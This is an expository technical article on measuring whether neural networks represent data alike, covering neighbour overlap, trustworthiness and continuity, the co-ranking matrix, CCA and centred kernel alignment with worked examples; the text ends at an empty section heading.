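# Measuring whether neural networks represent data alike: mutual nearest neighbours, CKA, CKNNA and information imbalance

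## Comparing the internal representations of two networks

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, such as a label for a photograph or a guess at the next word of a text. The list that a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input. Two networks that differ in design, in training data, or only in the random numbers from which training began will produce different lists for the same photograph. Researchers who study representational similarity examine whether the networks still arrange a set of inputs in the same way, with the same photographs close together and the same ones far apart. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty scores for measuring this.

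Comparing two networks' outputs is simpler than comparing their representations and is sometimes enough, but networks can give the same answers using quite different representations, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. Easy test inputs can also hide differences that harder inputs would reveal.

When two networks have different depths, a similarity score can show which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 language models in this way and found that layers at proportionally similar depths tend to resemble each other most. Repeating the measurement during training shows how a layer's representation changes and when it settles. A score can also help in choosing a pretrained model to learn from. In the model library of *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), the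 share of nearest neighbours that two encoders (networks that turn inputs into vectors) had in common tracked success on later tasks better than centred kernel alignment (CKA), a correlation over all pairwise similarities. The scores also supply much of the evidence for the claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that networks with different data, objectives and modalities are converging to a shared model of reality.

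### From coordinates to relations

A comparison starts from n paired inputs. The two inputs in a pair can be identical or different versions of the same item. Huh and colleagues, for example, gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions of those images to language models. A layer's n representations form the rows of an n × d matrix X, where row i is the representation of item i and d is the layer's width, the number of coordinates in each representation. Row i must refer to the same item in both networks' matrices, but the widths may differ.

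A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must choose how to get one row per item. Wolfram and Schein kept only the last token's vector. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instead averaged the vectors of a sentence's tokens. They left out the first token because, in most of their models, its vector was orders of magnitude longer than the rest and inflated the results.

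Comparing two such matrices column by column fails because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons, and the weights of the next layer to match, gives a network that computes exactly the same function. So coordinate 17 of one network need not respond to the same items as coordinate 17 of the other, even if the two networks are otherwise identical. If the layers have different widths, their neurons can't even be paired one to one.

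One could still search for each neuron's closest match in the other network. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did so under favourable conditions, using five copies of the language model GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. For every neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each other copy, over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the best correlation available after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons, which approximates a rotation. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with about 4% in the small model. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that this share rose during the training of small GPT-2 models, from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. The cut-off of 0.5 is a convention,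 and at 0.4 the final share is 11.3%, but by any of these counts most neurons have no close counterpart.

Individual coordinates are not completely arbitrary, though. de Varda and colleagues compared the small language model Pythia-160M with a range of other models on 627 sentences. They matched each coordinate of one model to its best-correlated coordinate in the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation of the coordinates. The difference is tiny, but the correlation was higher without the rotation in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation fitted to align the two models did far better than either, so most of what the models share does not line up with single coordinates.

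To get round this problem, researchers measure how close every item lies to every other inside each network, then compare the two sets of measurements. Wolfram and Schein took 2,048 texts from the web and looked for the ten nearest neighbours of one of them, a notice about an ice-climbing course. Layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B had seven of the ten in common. The neighbours had little to do with climbing, but many of them ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which may be what both layers had picked up. At layer 30, Llama had ten completely different neighbours, six of which were also among the ten at layer 40 of Gemma. Two networks can therefore place the same items close together for reasons that are superficial or unknown.

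### Distance, kernel and neighbour rank

The usual distance between items i and j is the Euclidean distance, the length of x_i − x_j, where x_i is row i of X. Cosine similarity is the inner product of x_i and x_j divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions).

A kernel is the n-by-n table of similarities between all pairs of items in one representation. If similarity is measured by the inner product, the table is K = XXᵀ. It also determines the distances between items, since the squared distance between i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. The table's size doesn't depend on the width d, so a layer with 768 coordinates and one with 4,096 both yield n-by-n tables, which are easy to compare.

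Neighbour ranks keep only the order of the distances from each item, not their sizes. The neighbour rank of j from i is the place of j when all items other than i are sorted by their distance from i, with the nearest item at rank 1. Ranks need not be symmetric, because a remote item's nearest neighbour may have many other items closer to it.

### What a score should ignore

A similarity score should not change when a representation is transformed in a way that preserves the arrangement of its items. The main such transformation is rotation, which in this literature usually means any orthogonal transformation, including reflections and reorderings of the coordinates. If Q is orthogonal, then (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the kernel, the distances and the angles all stay the same. Uniform scaling multiplies every coordinate by the same positive factor, so all distances change by that factor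 and their ranks stay the same. A shift adds the same vector to every item. It preserves distances but changes inner products and cosines, which depend on the origin, so many scores first subtract the mean of each column. Without this step, a neighbour score based on cosine similarity can change under a shift.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity score should not be invariant to all invertible linear maps of a layer's output, which include maps that stretch some directions a hundredfold and squeeze others. The next layer usually applies a linear step that could undo such a map and leave the network's behaviour unchanged, but the map would still affect training. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different random starts tend to develop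 similar directions of large variation. A score that ignores stretching would rate two networks that match only in these directions no higher than two that match only in directions of small variation.

They also proved that such a score becomes useless once the width reaches the number of items. Let X and Y be n × d matrices with d ≥ n and linearly independent rows, which matrices of this shape generally have.

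1. Add d − n rows to X, independent of one another and at right angles to the rows already there. The result is a square, invertible matrix X′.
2. Do the same with Y to get Y′.
3. Set A = X′⁻¹Y′. This is an invertible linear map with X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of that equation read XA = Y.

So an invertible linear map turns X into Y, whatever X and Y are. A score that is unchanged by all such maps must therefore give X and Y the same value when each is compared with any third representation, even if X comes from a trained network and Y from a random number generator.

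This is normal for large models. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096 and Gemma-2-9B has a width of 3,584, both well above the 2,048 texts used to compare their nearest neighbours. A measure that ignores only rotation, uniform scaling and shift avoids this problem, because those changes cannot turn one arrangement of items into an arbitrary other one. However, no measure that ignores rotation can detect the slight agreement between individual coordinates that de Varda and colleagues found.

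### Six items on a line

In a small example, representations A and B each have width 1, so they assign a single number to each of six items, P to U. Each item's number in B is the absolute value of its number in A, which folds the number line at zero.

| | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −18 | −11 | −2 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 18 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

A network can perform such a fold by adding the outputs of two units, one that outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and one that does the same for −x. The example uses plain distance because cosine similarity on a line is always 1 or −1. Each row in the tables of neighbour ranks shows the ranks measured from one item. In A, for instance, R lies 3 from S, 7 from T, 9 from Q, 16 from P and 17 from U, so R's row ranks them in that order.

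Neighbour ranks in A:

| from | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Q | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| S | 5 | 3 | 1 | – | 2 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| U | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |

Neighbour ranks in B:

| from | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | – | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
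| R | 5 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| S | 5 | 3 | 1 | – | 2 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | 4 |
| U | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | – |

Folding keeps each item's distance from zero but discards which side it was on. Distances between items on the same side don't change. These are the distances among P, Q and R and those among S, T and U, six of the fifteen. The other nine shrink, some slightly (R and S go from 3 apart to 1) and some greatly (P and U go from 33 to 3). In the uncentred inner-product kernel, the entry for P and Q is 198 in both representations, while the entry for P and U changes from −270 to 270. An item's position in A determines its position in B, but not the reverse, because a 15 in B could have come from 15 or −15 in A.

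### Near and far, who and how far

The fold affects some items more than others. R, S and T are close to the fold and remain one another's two nearest neighbours, and the row for S is the same in both tables. For P and Q, however, U moves from last place to first. A local score uses only each item's closest neighbours, whereas a global score uses the arrangement of the whole set, usually through all pairs at once, so a long distance like the one between P and U can affect it strongly.

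A separate choice is whether a score records which items are close or how close they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the first as "who is near whom". This choice is easy to confuse with the choice between local and global scores, because the best-known local scores count shared neighbours, while the best-known global ones, including CKA, use numerical similarities. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that comparing these two kinds of score changes two things at once. They built the missing combinations, such as a global score that records only which items a minimum spanning tree links (the n − 1 links that join all n items with the least total length).

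Distances contain more information than ranks, and a full set of ranks contains more than a list of the nearest few neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders the criteria for agreement by strength in this way, and notes that a nonlinear change to all distances that preserves their order can lower CKA but leaves every set of neighbours the same. Suppose another network placed the six items so that every distance was the square root of the one in A, which is possible with five coordinates. Its rank table would be identical to A's, although the longest distance would be about 3.3 times the shortest instead of 11 times. A rank can also change when the distance does not. P and Q are 7 apart in both A and B, but the fold puts U between them, so Q drops from P's nearest neighbour to its second nearest.

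## Neighbour overlap and rank tables before 2019

Researchers compared rank tables like the two above long before they applied them to neural networks. They used the comparison to check dimension-reduction methods. A photograph or a gene measurement may have thousands of coordinates, and these methods replace them with two or three so that a person can see the whole dataset on a map. Comparing the rank tables shows whether neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data. The map and the data are two representations of the same n items with different numbers of coordinates, so a score that compares them can also compare two networks.

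### False neighbours and lost neighbours

Some loss is unavoidable when data are flattened into a map. Flattening a globe, for example, means either cutting it, which separates neighbours, or squashing it, which brings opposite sides together. Venna and Kaski (2005), in *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity*, score the two errors separately, using measures from their 2001 paper. Trustworthiness falls when items far apart in the data become neighbours on the map, and continuity falls when neighbours in the data end up far apart on the map.

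Suppose item j is among the k nearest neighbours of item i on the map but has rank r in the data, with r greater than k. The error for this pair is r − k, the number of places by which j falls outside the neighbourhood. Trustworthiness is

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × (sum of r − k over all such pairs).

Continuity has the same formula with map and data exchanged. The factor in front of the sum makes the score 0 in the worst case, where each item's k neighbours on the map are its k farthest items in the data (for k below n/2). Those neighbours have ranks n − k to n − 1, so the errors for one item add up to k(2n − 3k − 1)/2. Venna and Kaski got a score of about 0.5 from random neighbourhoods, because a random neighbour is on average in the middle of the ranking.

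For the six items, let A be the data and B the map, with k = 1.

| Item | Nearest in B | Its rank in A | Nearest in A | Its rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | U | 5 | Q | 2 |
| Q | U | 5 | P | 3 |
| R | S | 1 | S | 1 |
| S | R | 1 | R | 1 |
| T | R | 2 | S | 2 |
| U | P | 5 | T | 3 |

The errors in the third column add up to 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 13, so trustworthiness is 1 − 26/48, or 0.46. The errors in the last column add up to 6, so continuity is 0.75. The fold squashes the line without cutting it, but it puts U next to P, which comes from the opposite end of the line, and trustworthiness drops slightly below the 0.5 that random neighbours would get here.

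The two scores can disagree just as much on real data. Venna and Kaski mapped 1,278 samples of human gene activity, each with 1,339 genes. One of the methods they used, curvilinear component analysis, tries to preserve only the distances that are short on the map. It was one of the two best methods for trustworthiness and the worst for continuity. They argued that trustworthiness often matters more, since viewers see the neighbours on the map. That argument doesn't apply to a pair of networks, because neither representation is the original and the choice of which to treat as the map is arbitrary.

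### Counting shared neighbours

A simpler approach is to ignore how far misplaced neighbours have moved and count the ones that stay. Let N_A(i) be the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in A, leaving out i itself, and N_B(i) the same set in B. The k-neighbour overlap is

overlap(k) = (1/nk) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

the average share of neighbours that the two representations have in common. Chen and Buja (2009), in *Local Multidimensional Scaling for Nonlinear Dimension Reduction, Graph Drawing and Proximity Analysis*, used it to choose between maps, under the name local continuity meta-criterion. They credit Akkucuk and Carroll with developing similar measures independently in 2006.

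Statisticians had counted shared neighbours earlier still, to test whether two sets of measurements on the same items are related at all. Friedman and Rafsky (1983), in *Graph-Theoretic Measures of Multivariate Association and Prediction*, wanted tests that would detect non-monotonic relationships. The fold is one of these, since B falls and then rises as A increases. According to *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013), their method links every item to its k nearest neighbours in each set of measurements, then counts the links that occur in both. The test does not use long distances, which helps with relationships like the fold but probably makes it weaker than correlation-like scores when the relationship is monotonic.

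At k = 1, only R and S keep their nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 2/6. At k = 2, R, S and T each keep both neighbours, P keeps one, and Q and U keep none, which gives 7/12.

Some of this overlap would occur by chance. To calculate how much, suppose B is unrelated to A, so that each of the n − 1 other items is equally likely to be among item i's neighbours in B.

1. B gives i exactly k neighbours out of n − 1 candidates, so any particular candidate is one of them with probability k/(n − 1).
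2. A's neighbourhood of i contains k candidates. On average, k × k/(n − 1) of them are also neighbours in B.
3. Dividing by k gives an expected overlap of k/(n − 1) for item i. It is the same for every item, so it is also the average over all of them.

The argument needs no assumption about the shape of either arrangement or about its width. Chen and Buja obtained the same value from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement, and subtracted it from the overlap. For the six items the results are:

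| k | Overlap | Chance level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The raw overlap rises to 1 at k = n − 1 for any representations, because every other item is then a neighbour. After subtraction, almost all the agreement is in the two nearest neighbours. Subtraction also lowers the highest possible score to 1 − k/(n − 1), so even identical representations score only 0.6 at k = 2.

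Akkucuk and Carroll expressed the overlap as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above chance. Chen and Buja thought this unhelpful in most applications, since even weak structure produces an extreme z-score. Such a score shows that two representations agree more than expected by chance, which is a much weaker finding than close agreement.

Chen and Buja tried the score on 698 images of a sculpted face, 64 by 64 pixels each, which differed only in left-right pose, up-down pose and lighting. They reduced the 4,096 pixel values to three coordinates and compared each image's six nearest neighbours before and after. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, preserved 43% of the neighbours. Isomap, which measures long distances as chains of short hops, preserved 75%, and Chen and Buja's own method preserved 87%. Choosing neighbours at random would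 preserve less than 1%. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they had tuned it to maximise this score.

They also used the score to choose k. On the sculpted face, the overlap minus chance peaked at k = 8. On 1,965 video frames of a real face, it kept rising up to k = 150, the largest value they plotted. With that many frames, chance overlap at k = 150 is only 150/1,964, or about 8%, so subtracting it changes little. They switched to a stricter baseline, the overlap that ordinary multidimensional scaling (a standard method that tries to preserve all distances) achieved on the same frames. Against that baseline, a map built from each frame's four nearest neighbours did best for k up to 8.

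When Chen and Buja define the score for a whole population instead of a sample, they fix the share of the data that counts as a neighbourhood, not the number of neighbours. This matters when datasets differ in size. Ten neighbours are 1% of a thousand items but 0.001% of a million, so overlap at k = 10 tests much finer detail in the larger dataset.

### The co-ranking matrix

Trustworthiness, continuity and overlap all use the same information, the rank of each item from each other item in both representations. Lee and Verleysen, in *Rank-based quality assessment of nonlinear dimensionality reduction*, observed that many such criteria depend on blocks of a single table, the co-ranking matrix. In *Quality assessment of nonlinear dimensionality reduction based on K-ary neighborhoods*, from 2008, they wrote the existing scores out in that form. The entry in row a and column b is the number of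 ordered pairs (i, j) for which j has rank a from i in A and rank b from i in B. The six items have 30 ordered pairs:

| | B rank 1 | B rank 2 | B rank 3 | B rank 4 | B rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A rank 1** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **A rank 2** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **A rank 3** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **A rank 4** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **A rank 5** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The 3 in the bottom left corner, for example, is the number of pairs that are farthest in A and nearest in B: U as seen from P, U as seen from Q, and P as seen from U. *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* (2011) points out that every pair would lie on the diagonal if the ranks agreed perfectly. This matrix would then have a 6 in each diagonal cell and 0 elsewhere.

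Cutting the matrix after row k and column k leaves four blocks. The top-left block holds the pairs that are neighbours in both representations, so its total divided by nk is the overlap. At k = 1 the block is the single entry 2, giving 2/6. At k = 2 its entries are 2, 2, 1 and 2, giving 7/12. If the representations are unrelated, each of the matrix's (n − 1)² cells holds an average of n/(n − 1) of the n(n − 1) pairs. The top-left block has k² cells, so dividing its expected total by nk gives a chance overlap of k/(n − 1), as before.

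The bottom-left block contains the false neighbours, close in B but not in A, and the top-right block contains the lost ones. Every item has exactly one neighbour of each rank, so each row and column adds up to n, and the two blocks always have equal totals. In the example, both contain five pairs at k = 2. Showing whether a map squashes or tears therefore requires the size of the errors as well as their number. Trustworthiness weights each pair in the bottom-left block by how far it lies below row k, and continuity weights each pair in the top-right block by how far it lies beyond column k. The weighted sums are 13 and 9, giving a trustworthiness of 0.57 and a continuity of 0.70.

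Lee and Verleysen checked that such weighting identifies the right type of error, using a thousand points from the surface of a sphere. They flattened the sphere once with Sammon's mapping, which tends to crush it, and once with curvilinear component analysis, which tends to tear it. They plotted five pairs of scores, each measuring overall quality and the type of error. In all five pairs, curvilinear component analysis scored better for quality, and the two methods erred in opposite directions.

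Exchanging A and B reflects the matrix across its diagonal. The total of the top-left block stays the same, so overlap is the same in both directions, but the first row and first column swap places. In the example, all six entries in the first row lie in the first three columns, so an item's nearest neighbour in A is always among its three nearest in B. Half of the entries in the first column lie in the bottom row, so half of the nearest neighbours in B are the farthest items in A. A score that uses only the first row, such as information imbalance (introduced in 2021), can therefore differ between A to B and B to A. This can be an advantage when one representation determines the other but not the reverse, as A determines B here. Friedman and Rafsky had already proposed an asymmetric coefficient for how well one set of measurements predicts another.

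### Neighbours of words

Neighbour overlap also became the usual way to compare word embeddings, which assign each word a vector learned from text. The 2018 paper *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability* links this practice to older comparisons of automatically built thesauri, citing work from 1971. When two word embeddings are compared, both come from training, as with two networks, and neither is computed from the other.

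Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, compared the ten nearest neighbours of each word by cosine similarity. In one example, they trained the embedding method word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, changing only the random start. The three pairs of runs shared four, three and five neighbours of "international", an average overlap of 40%. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three runs. The average overlap was hundreds of times the roughly 0.1% expected by chance with a vocabulary of 10,508 words, but more than half of the neighbours still changed on average between runs of the same method on the same text. An overlap of 40% between two different models would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between two runs of the same model.

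The average overlap ranged from 22% for punctuation marks to 47% for numerals, with nouns at 30%. It was higher when both embeddings came from the same kind of text. For GloVe, another embedding method, ten neighbours gave about the same result as a hundred, but for word2vec the overlap of rarer words rose steeply as k increased. A comparison of the two methods could therefore give a different result at another k.

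Some of these studies replaced the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. *Word Embeddings* (2020) notes that each can be converted into the other. If two lists of length k share m items, the overlap is m/k and the Jaccard coefficient is m/(2k − m), so four shared neighbours out of ten give an overlap of 0.4 and a Jaccard coefficient of 0.25. The conversion works for a single item but not for an average over items, because the relation is nonlinear. If one word keeps all ten neighbours and another keeps none, the average overlap and the average Jaccard coefficient are both 0.5. If each word keeps five, the average overlap is still 0.5, but the average Jaccard coefficient is 0.33.

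The formula applies unchanged to the layers of neural networks. Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues (2022) define neighbourhood overlap exactly as above in *DADApy*, a software package for analysing high-dimensional data, and the mutual nearest-neighbour score of Huh and colleagues (2024) is the same average. Glielmo and colleagues treat an overlap of 0 as a sign of completely independent representations. Independent representations actually score k/(n − 1) on average, which is close to 0 when k is far smaller than n.

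## Centred kernel alignment and its failures, 2019–2025

Unlike neighbour overlap, centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the numerical similarities between all pairs of items. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proposed using it instead of canonical correlation analysis to compare neural networks, and it became the usual score. By 2025, other researchers had found that a few items can determine its value, and that its ordinary form gives high scores to random numbers when there are few items and many coordinates.

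### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's that correlate as strongly as possible over the n items. It then finds more such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower representation has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

Because CCA's weights can take any values, stretching or squeezing a representation doesn't change the score. For the same reason, every correlation is 1 once the width reaches the number of items, which makes CCA useless. To limit this problem, a variant called SVCCA first drops the directions in which a representation varies least, and another, PWCCA, gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a representation.

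### Building CKA

The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a measure of similarity and compute the kernels K (from X) and L (from Y). The linear form uses the inner product, K = XXᵀ. The Gaussian form uses K_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for an item and itself, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.0003 at 4σ. Researchers usually set the bandwidth σ to a fraction of the median distance, so that uniform scaling has no effect.
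2. Centre both tables. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole table. In matrix form this is HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ and 1 is a column of n ones. For the linear kernel, it has the same effect as subtracting each coordinate's mean, so shifts no longer matter.
3. Multiply the centred tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)². The result is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)². It is large when the pairs that are similar in X are also similar in Y.
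4. Normalise: CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)). This is the cosine similarity between the two centred tables, each written out as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1.

Gretton and colleagues had introduced HSIC in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. With linear kernels, it equals the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of X and every coordinate of Y. This follows from the identity tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖XᵀY‖², where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries. For centred X and Y, linear CKA is therefore

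‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

The kernel determines which kinds of dependence HSIC can detect. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007) explain in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* that a linear kernel detects only dependence that appears in covariances. With a Gaussian kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent.

The linear kernel largely misses the fold because most of the covariance on one side of zero cancels the covariance on the other. When each representation has only one coordinate, linear CKA and CCA's average squared correlation both equal the squared correlation. Here the correlation is −0.27, so linear CKA is about 0.07, even though R, S and T keep both of their nearest neighbours. The squared correlation averages 1/(n − 1), or 0.2, over all possible pairings of the six values of A with the six values of B. The fold therefore scores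 below chance on linear CKA but above chance on neighbour overlap.

Gaussian CKA with σ set to 0.2 times the median distance gives 0.96 for the same items. Much of that score comes from the diagonal, because every item has a similarity of 1 with itself and most other entries are close to 0, so both similarity matrices resemble the identity matrix. As σ grows, Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA, by a 2022 theorem of Alvarez cited in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025). Increasing the bandwidth σ therefore shifts the score from measuring local similarity to measuring global similarity.

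### The weight of large variance

Linear CKA can also be written in terms of principal components, the directions of greatest variation. Let λ_i be the amount of variation in X along its i-th component, and let u_i be the unit vector that lists the n items' positions along it. Let μ_j and v_j be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / √(Σᵢ λ_i² × Σⱼ μ_j²).

CCA's average squared correlation is the same double sum without the weights λ_i μ_j, divided by the smaller width. Suppose two representations each have 100 components, the first with variance 100, about half the total, and the others with variance 1. If they share only the first component, CKA is 0.99 and CCA is 0.01. If they share only the other 99, CKA is 0.01 and CCA is 0.99.

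Kornblith and colleagues saw this weighting as an advantage, because it favours the directions that different training runs share. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they found about ten such directions near the output.

Low-variance components can still be important, though. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt removed them from representations in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*. CKA hardly changed, even when this made classifiers trained on the representations much less accurate.

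### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer of another copy and checked whether it was in the same position. They left out the output layer, so guessing would succeed about one time in nine.

| Score | Correct layer found |
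|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2 × median | 80.6% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 × median | 99.1% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

CKA's success depended on normalisation. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without that step, found only 22.2% of the layers, presumably because layers with large activations scored highly against every layer.

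The gap between the scores was much smaller for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. All the scores beat chance there, and CCA's average squared correlation was among the best. CCA's failure on the first network may therefore be partly due to that network's design, in which layers differ in width. Islam and colleagues later ran a benchmark with six kinds of test. CKA clearly did best for language models, but for image models it did worse than versions that keep only each item's nearest neighbours, an idea related to CKNNA.

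The layer-matching test assumes that networks trained from different random starts learn similar representations, but Ding and colleagues found that CCA, CKA and other scores disagree on whether they do. The test also checks only whether the corresponding layer scores highest, so a score could pass even if all its values were much too high.

### A few dominant images

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used linear CKA to compare every layer of an image classifier with every other layer, and found long runs of consecutive layers with almost the same representation. This "block structure" appeared in networks that were large relative to their training data. In each block, the first principal component explained most of the variance and was nearly the same from layer to layer. The blocks were very different between training runs of the same design.

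Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block structure to a few test images whose values on the first component were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one training run of a 164-layer network, these images had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones, which explains why the blocks differed between runs. Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the first network than the photographs did.

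The researchers then left the dominant images out of the comparison. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block structure in all three training runs they examined, and removing 1% was enough in one run. The Gaussian and cosine kernels they tried also responded to the dominant images, but the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks.

The high CKA score is correct here, since the layers do share a strong response to certain backgrounds. When the first principal component of each layer holds nearly all of that layer's variance, CKA is close to the squared cosine between those two components. The score then contains little information about the other 90% or more of the images, although a reader would naturally take it to describe all of them.

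Adding a seventh item, V, at 100 in both A and B has the same effect. Linear CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.87, although the other six items have not moved. Neighbour overlap at k = 1 falls from 2/6 to 2/7, because V is no other item's nearest neighbour and its own nearest neighbour is U in A but P in B.

### Moving a group of items

Outlying items can also make similar representations look different. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when part of a representation moves. Start with a centred representation X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a group S of the items in place and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. If S makes up a share ρ of the items, linear CKA between X and the copy tends, as c grows, to

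[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²] × √γ.

Here γ = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i² is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. It equals the width if the variance is the same in every direction and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. The formula takes this form because, after a long move, almost all the variation in the copy lies between the two groups, so CKA reflects only how much of X's original variation lay between those same groups.

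In the extreme case, only one item moves. If there are 10,000 items, γ is 25 and the item has average length, CKA approaches about 0.0005 as the item moves ever further from the rest, even though the other 9,999 items are still arranged exactly as before.

Moving some of the points in a representation can lower CKA without changing what the network does with the representation. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move, that layer's output stays the same. Davari and colleagues tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using representations from the last layer before the output. They found the boundaries that best separated the classes, then moved one class in a direction that didn't cross them. CKA quickly fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier could still classify the images in both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single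 image also lowered CKA, but only at much larger distances.

Davari and colleagues ran a similar test with artificial data, drawing 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional unit cubes whose centres were 1.1 apart. When they moved one cube away, CKA soon fell below 0.2 for both the linear kernel and wider Gaussian kernels. They argue that the move preserves local structure because the points in each cube stay in place relative to one another. However, it only partly preserves nearest neighbours. Two points in the same cube are typically about 13 apart, so an offset of 1.1 makes little difference, and many points start with near neighbours in the other cube. These points lose those neighbours when the cubes separate, so neighbour overlap should also fall, though not to zero.

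The move did not affect a Gaussian kernel with σ at 0.2 times the median distance. Davari and colleagues suspected that such a narrow kernel may capture only trivial relationships, and arithmetic supports them. The kernel gives two points at the median distance a similarity of e^−12.5, or about 0.000004. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all the original distances are close to the median, so the similarity matrix before the move is almost an identity matrix.

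Davari and colleagues even retrained a classifier to produce a chosen table of CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. When they gave the first and last layers a high CKA similarity, accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. They also produced tables that looked like a Christmas tree and a carrot. In a network retrained to make all its layers look similar, part of one class had moved far from everything else, much as in the theorem.

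These were deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues say some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. But ordinary training can also produce a small group of extreme items, as the images with blue backgrounds show. Whether a drop in CKA is an error also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. When a class moves away from the others, the distances in the representation change, but the information available to a linear classifier may not.

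CKA can also be high when networks' features differ. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a network trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The networks' filters looked very different, and classifiers trained on their features differed in accuracy. An untrained early layer probably preserves much of how similar the raw images are to one another, which would be enough for a high score.

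### Why random representations score high

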